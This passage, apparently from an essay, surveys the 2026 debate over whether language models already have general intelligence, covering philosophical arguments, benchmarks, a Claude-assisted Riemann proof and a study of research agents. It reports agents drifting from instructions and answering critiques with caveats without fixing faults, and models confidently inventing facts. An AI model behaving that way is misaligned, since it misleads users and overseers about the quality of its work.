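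Researchers could test both rules in the arena by always putting food behind the taller of two doors, for example, or behind the door that the subject did not choose last time. They would not explain the rules in words, and they would give every subject the same limited number of trials, with food, money or points as the reward. The last trials would use new doors in a new place, to show whether the subject had learned the rule or only what particular doors looked like. In a control condition, the location of the food would be random. Any subject that still did better than chance must be using something other than a rule, such as smell, an experimenter's movements or a fault in the software.

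Researchers would need more than one session to test whether the learning lasts. *Continual-ARC* (2026) proposes to test this with a long series of ARC tasks in which earlier rules return in new puzzles. A system would solve the new puzzles quickly if it had kept the rule, but fail them if it had stored only the old answers. Researchers could also test rats and children in the arena again a week later. The language model would start the later session without its old conversation unless its harness had saved it, so researchers should test it with and without its saved notes.

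Such a test could check the claim that animals are general but less capable. If the claim is true, rats should learn the easy version of every kind of rule, only more slowly than children. The same comparison would work for software, as long as its developers had not seen the rules first.

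## The argument from what language models already do

Language models write software, explain legal documents and prove theorems. We would accept that a person who did all this had general intelligence without first testing them on grid puzzles. Some researchers conclude that the models have it too, and therefore that AGI already exists.

### An early statement

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), when ChatGPT was less than a year old. They said that models like ChatGPT were general in five ways: the topics they cover, the tasks they do, the kinds of input they accept, the languages they use, and their ability to take new instructions.

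Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument depends most on language models' ability to follow new instructions. Earlier programs did only the tasks that engineers had planned for, but a language model will attempt a new task if a user describes it or shows a few examples. Computer scientists call this in-context learning. For example, they define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". A model that has never seen the word has to work from the definition.

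They admitted that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They claimed only that the models were general, and compared them to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose.

Their claim covers almost any information task that people can do, as long as the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and performance can be measured. The last condition excludes a lot of intellectual work, such as choosing a research question, which nobody has an agreed way to score.

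Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also divide objections into two kinds. An empirical objection is that a machine built in a certain way will fail some test, and passing the test answers it. A prescriptive objection is that the machine must be built in a particular way, however well it does on tests. They reject prescriptive objections because they think a well-made test should be enough.

### The case in Nature

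The fullest version of the argument came in February 2026 from two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist: Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature. They start from a common definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

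1. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer their intelligence from how they talk, act and solve problems.
2. No single observation settles the matter, but the evidence adds up.
3. Language models now provide the same kind of evidence, and more of it than we ask of most people.
4. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine, so we should draw the same conclusion.

Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. Johnson describes the evidence as three tiers, each more demanding than the one before.

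| Tier | What it requires | Have language models met it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | No, but hardly any person has either |

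Chen and colleagues also think general intelligence doesn't require perfection, the ability to do every task, or a mind that works like a human's. People can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. Chen and colleagues don't think it requires a body or goals of one's own. They set aside the view that even people lack general intelligence.

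### Whether the same inference works for a machine

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied at Daily Nous that an inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know, including what produced the behaviour. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance is much weaker evidence in a town where many people make convincing plastic fruit.

The same applies to exams. Suppose that out of 100 candidates, 30 know the law, one has memorised stolen answers, and only these 31 pass. Then 97% of those who pass know the law. If 30 candidates had memorised the answers instead of one, only half of those who pass would know the law. A model is much more likely than a person to have memorised the answers, so it isn't prejudice to treat a model's pass as weaker evidence of knowledge.

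Maudlin also argues that behaviour alone can never be enough to show intelligence, because a large enough table of prepared answers could hold any typed conversation without being intelligent. This is true in principle, but no such table could exist. An alphabet of 30 characters allows more than 10¹⁴⁷ messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model fits on a few computers, so it can't be storing an answer to every possible message.

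Maudlin answers that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, its size is a separate matter, and that language models prove such a system can be small. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The impossible table refutes the claim that good answers are the same thing as intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that intelligence best explains them.

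A less extreme alternative is that the models can fill gaps between examples they have seen but can't go beyond them. One commenter on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* said there were strong theoretical reasons to believe this, but that people mostly do the same, even in science. Another replied that filling gaps is hard to distinguish from going beyond the examples when the data has many features.

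Suppose a program has learned from 1,000 examples, each with 10,000 unrelated features. A new example has a 99.8% chance of falling between the lowest and highest known values on any one feature, but only about a two-in-a-billion chance of doing so on all 10,000. In this sense nearly every new case lies outside the training data, so people who object that models fail outside their training data need to specify how far outside.

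### Whether several tests prove more than one

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, object that passing a series of tests can't establish general intelligence if none of the tests measures it, especially since they don't all measure the same thing.

That goes too far, because weak tests can support each other. Suppose a system with only narrow skills has a 30% chance of passing each of three tests. If the results are independent, it has only a 2.7% chance of passing all three. But if one cause lets it pass every test, such as training data full of similar questions, that chance could stay close to 30%. More tests therefore help only to the extent that they have different weaknesses. The conversations and exams in the first two tiers have some different weaknesses, but training on an enormous amount of text could have prepared a model for both.

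Subasioglu and Subasioglu make a better argument, that a model's score combines knowledge with the capacity to acquire it. We separate the two when we judge people, which is why we don't call an adult unintelligent for knowing nothing about a subject they have never come across. They conclude that exposure to similar material is uncontrolled in every test of current performance. Researchers can reduce that exposure, though, by asking questions whose answers nobody has published.

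### Marcus and his co-authors on benchmarks

The best-known reply to the Nature article came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Its longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that high scores on familiar tasks don't show that a system can cope with unfamiliar ones. It cites medical tests in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unreliable after small changes. A model that reaches the right diagnosis without the information the diagnosis depends on must be using something else, such as hints in the wording.

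This is good evidence against those medical tests. The economic evidence they cite is weaker. It includes a 2025 estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a survey in which few firms reported much benefit. But the estimate is a forecast, and even very capable new employees produce little until a firm has worked out what to do with them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen's group of changing the meaning of AGI. They say it originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition. That definition does demand more breadth than written exams can show. But it depends only on how much reward an agent gets, not on how the agent works, so it doesn't support their other complaint, that Chen's group judges by behaviour and ignores mechanisms.

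Their evidence about mechanisms is a comparison of how people and language models judge news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently. The difference is important, but the researchers found it by observing behaviour, so a broader test could include it.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better benchmark scores don't show that models meet the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the benchmarks don't test all of them. A structural requirement counts under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's rule only if systems without it fail at something, so anyone who proposes one should name a task that such systems can't do.

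### Autonomy and a body

Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't set themselves goals or act unprompted. They compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers but only when asked, and say that such an oracle would still be intelligent.

Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, thought this reply was far too quick. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires carrying knowledge from one field to another, forming new goals in new situations and adapting while pursuing them. If so, anyone who relies on the oracle example is only assuming that he is wrong.

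His condition combines the ability to start work without being asked with the ability to choose the next step, and a system could have one without the other. General intelligence does not require the first, since a junior lawyer who works only on assigned cases is no less intelligent for that. But a lawyer who could never decide what to look up next would be missing something important. Researchers can test whether models can choose their next steps by giving them long projects.

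Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require bodily movement. Their examples are the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move, and an imaginary alien that we know only by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, but call it human-centred bias to include movement. They could reply that movement isn't a cognitive task, but an animal that climbs or cracks nuts also has to perceive and plan.

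Conner thinks the reason for requiring a body is that a mind has to respond to feedback from its surroundings. But software can get feedback without a body, as it does in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Experience may also teach things that text leaves out. According to a contributor at Leiter Reports, law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He says this is because the models learn from written judgments, which omit many of the real reasons for a decision. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because nobody writes those reasons down. But a person who had only read judgments would have the same problem, so the models may lack information rather than intelligence.

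### Invented facts and slow learning

Language models sometimes state invented facts with complete confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently. Critics at Daily Nous answer that the errors are different, and one commenter argues that a model's mistakes are much harder to predict than those of a philosophy professor, who can usually say which topics they are weak on.

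Whether a model can identify its doubtful answers matters more than how many errors it makes. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right. If it can flag the doubtful tenth of its answers, the user has to check only those; if the errors could be anywhere, the user has to check them all. An unreliable model can still have a broad range of abilities, but it may not be able to identify their limits.

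Models also need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues say this doesn't make them less intelligent, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. The comparison works if general intelligence means breadth of ability, but fails if it means the ability to learn. If both masters took up a new game, we would expect the one who learned chess faster to be ahead soon.

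A contributor at Leiter Reports makes a similar point about resources. He says praising a model that uses vast amounts of data and energy is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. He suggests comparing a machine with a person who has the same energy and space. Chen and colleagues regard efficiency as something companies want rather than part of intelligence, while Chollet makes it central to his definition of intelligence.

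### Research mathematics

Since the Nature article appeared, models have produced some evidence for the superhuman tier. The most striking example is a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that implies that the prime numbers are spread as evenly as possible. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the claim on 20 November 2026, saying he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's language model.

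He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is actually the Riemann hypothesis, so reviewers had to check that separately, which they did within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof, which is about 17 million lines long.

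Their certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general version, which the certificate doesn't mention. He is the only source for how much of the work Claude did, and he works for the company that makes Claude and used an internal version of it. He says he started from a 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. He says Claude then worked out how long a chain of transformations had to be, and "far outpaced" him near the end.

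Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed earlier proofs by language models as fast searches through existing techniques, sometimes on problems that were merely obscure. The Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, but it is harder to tell whether the proof contains a new idea because, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no person fully understands it yet.

The proof is very strong evidence of capability but weaker evidence of generality, because it comes from one field and a mathematician chose the approach. Deep Blue also beat the best human at chess, which people had regarded as a mark of intelligence.

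### Long software projects and AI research

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does well at long tasks on a computer, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives the company's figures. On a test of operating a computer, Astra completed 72.6% of tasks and took about 40 minutes for each, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating work with several steps. These tests cover broad practical skills, but without scores from office workers on the same tasks, the results don't show how close Astra is to human performance.

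The best source of independent evidence about long projects is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study led from Princeton University by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and work without constant instructions. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data have changed in ways that make a model unreliable.

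The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and access to the internet. Researchers who wrote the original papers, and who also co-wrote the study, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. Since the answers were not public, the agents couldn't have memorised them.

The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

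The agents' two research papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' ideas, but gave them up after small and unconvincing experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

Both agents stopped with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of time or money doesn't explain this. They also received criticism from another copy of the model, which they could ask to review their drafts. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found most serious. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

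The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, while the original authors had spent months on them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. They saw nearly all the same failures, but they didn't test Astra.

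Their results seem to conflict with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the tasks were very different. A model can use Lean to check at once whether a step is valid, whereas no program can check whether a research idea is worth another week of work. Kirgis and colleagues also list several projects in which agents reportedly beat human experts at improving a fixed score. Models may therefore be much better at tasks where they can check their own progress. The contrast could also arise because Alpöge guided Claude or because he used a different version of it. Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the same agent a mathematical question with a Lean checker and an open-ended question without one.

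### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

Company executives took up the philosophers' argument when OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on this time, and perhaps this model, as the moment when AGI was created. OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials, according to Business Standard.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. He also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both have a financial interest in the answer.

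ARC Prize wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and noted that the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria for AGI that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up. Australian specialists also disagreed with OpenAI that the "AGI era" had arrived, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

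The proof of the Riemann hypothesis restarted the dispute in November, this time over superintelligence. Elon Musk said the proof showed it had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports LeCun's reply that there was still no car that could drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. By December ARC Prize had recorded a perfect score for a later version of Astra, but it had said in advance that such a score would not prove AGI.

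### Disagreements over the word

Much of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about what the models can do, because people use "AGI" to mean different things. *Turing cycles*, a reply to the Nature article, describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of abilities, so models have it in one sense and lack it in another. It also objects to switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of robots from films. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, also notes that the term's meaning has shifted.

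| What AGI means | Who uses this meaning | What follows for Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can do almost all cognitive tasks that a person can | Chen and colleagues | They thought that earlier models already qualified |
| Can acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently | ARC Prize | ARC Prize doesn't claim that it qualifies |
| Is highly autonomous and outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI has made no formal claim |
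| Earns more than $100 billion in profit | OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement, as Subasioglu and Subasioglu report it | Depends on OpenAI's accounts |

The $100 billion definition has little to do with whether a program is generally intelligent. A company could reach that figure with a narrow program that sold well, and a generally intelligent program might never make a profit.

### Disagreements over facts

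Even if everyone adopted the same definition, they would still disagree about other questions, such as whether models can learn on the job. Agents can try to make up for their fixed networks by keeping notes, but those studied by Kirgis and colleagues kept a research log and still drifted from their instructions within six days. To see whether notes are enough, an employer could give an agent several months of work in an unfamiliar business, then compare it with a fresh copy that had neither the notes nor the experience. A new human employee doing the same work would show how much improvement to expect.

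The dispute about reliability is also partly factual. Researchers could have a model give a confidence level with each answer, then check whether 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Some questions should come from fields where the model has little training data, because people are normally more cautious about subjects they know less about.

Transfer, the use of old knowledge in a new kind of task, is the hardest to measure. LeCun's example of driving is less decisive than it looks because, as someone replied to him, a 17-year-old has had 17 years of experience before the first lesson. Self-driving cars also run on separate software, so their failures are weak evidence about Claude or Astra. A more informative test would give one of these models 20 hours of practice at controlling an unfamiliar machine and compare it with teenagers who had never used the machine either.

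The research agents provide more direct evidence about transfer. The same model could identify a paper's flaws as a reviewer but didn't apply that ability well as an author. People also find it easier to criticise a paper than to write one, so giving graduate students the same test would show whether the models' gap is unusually large.
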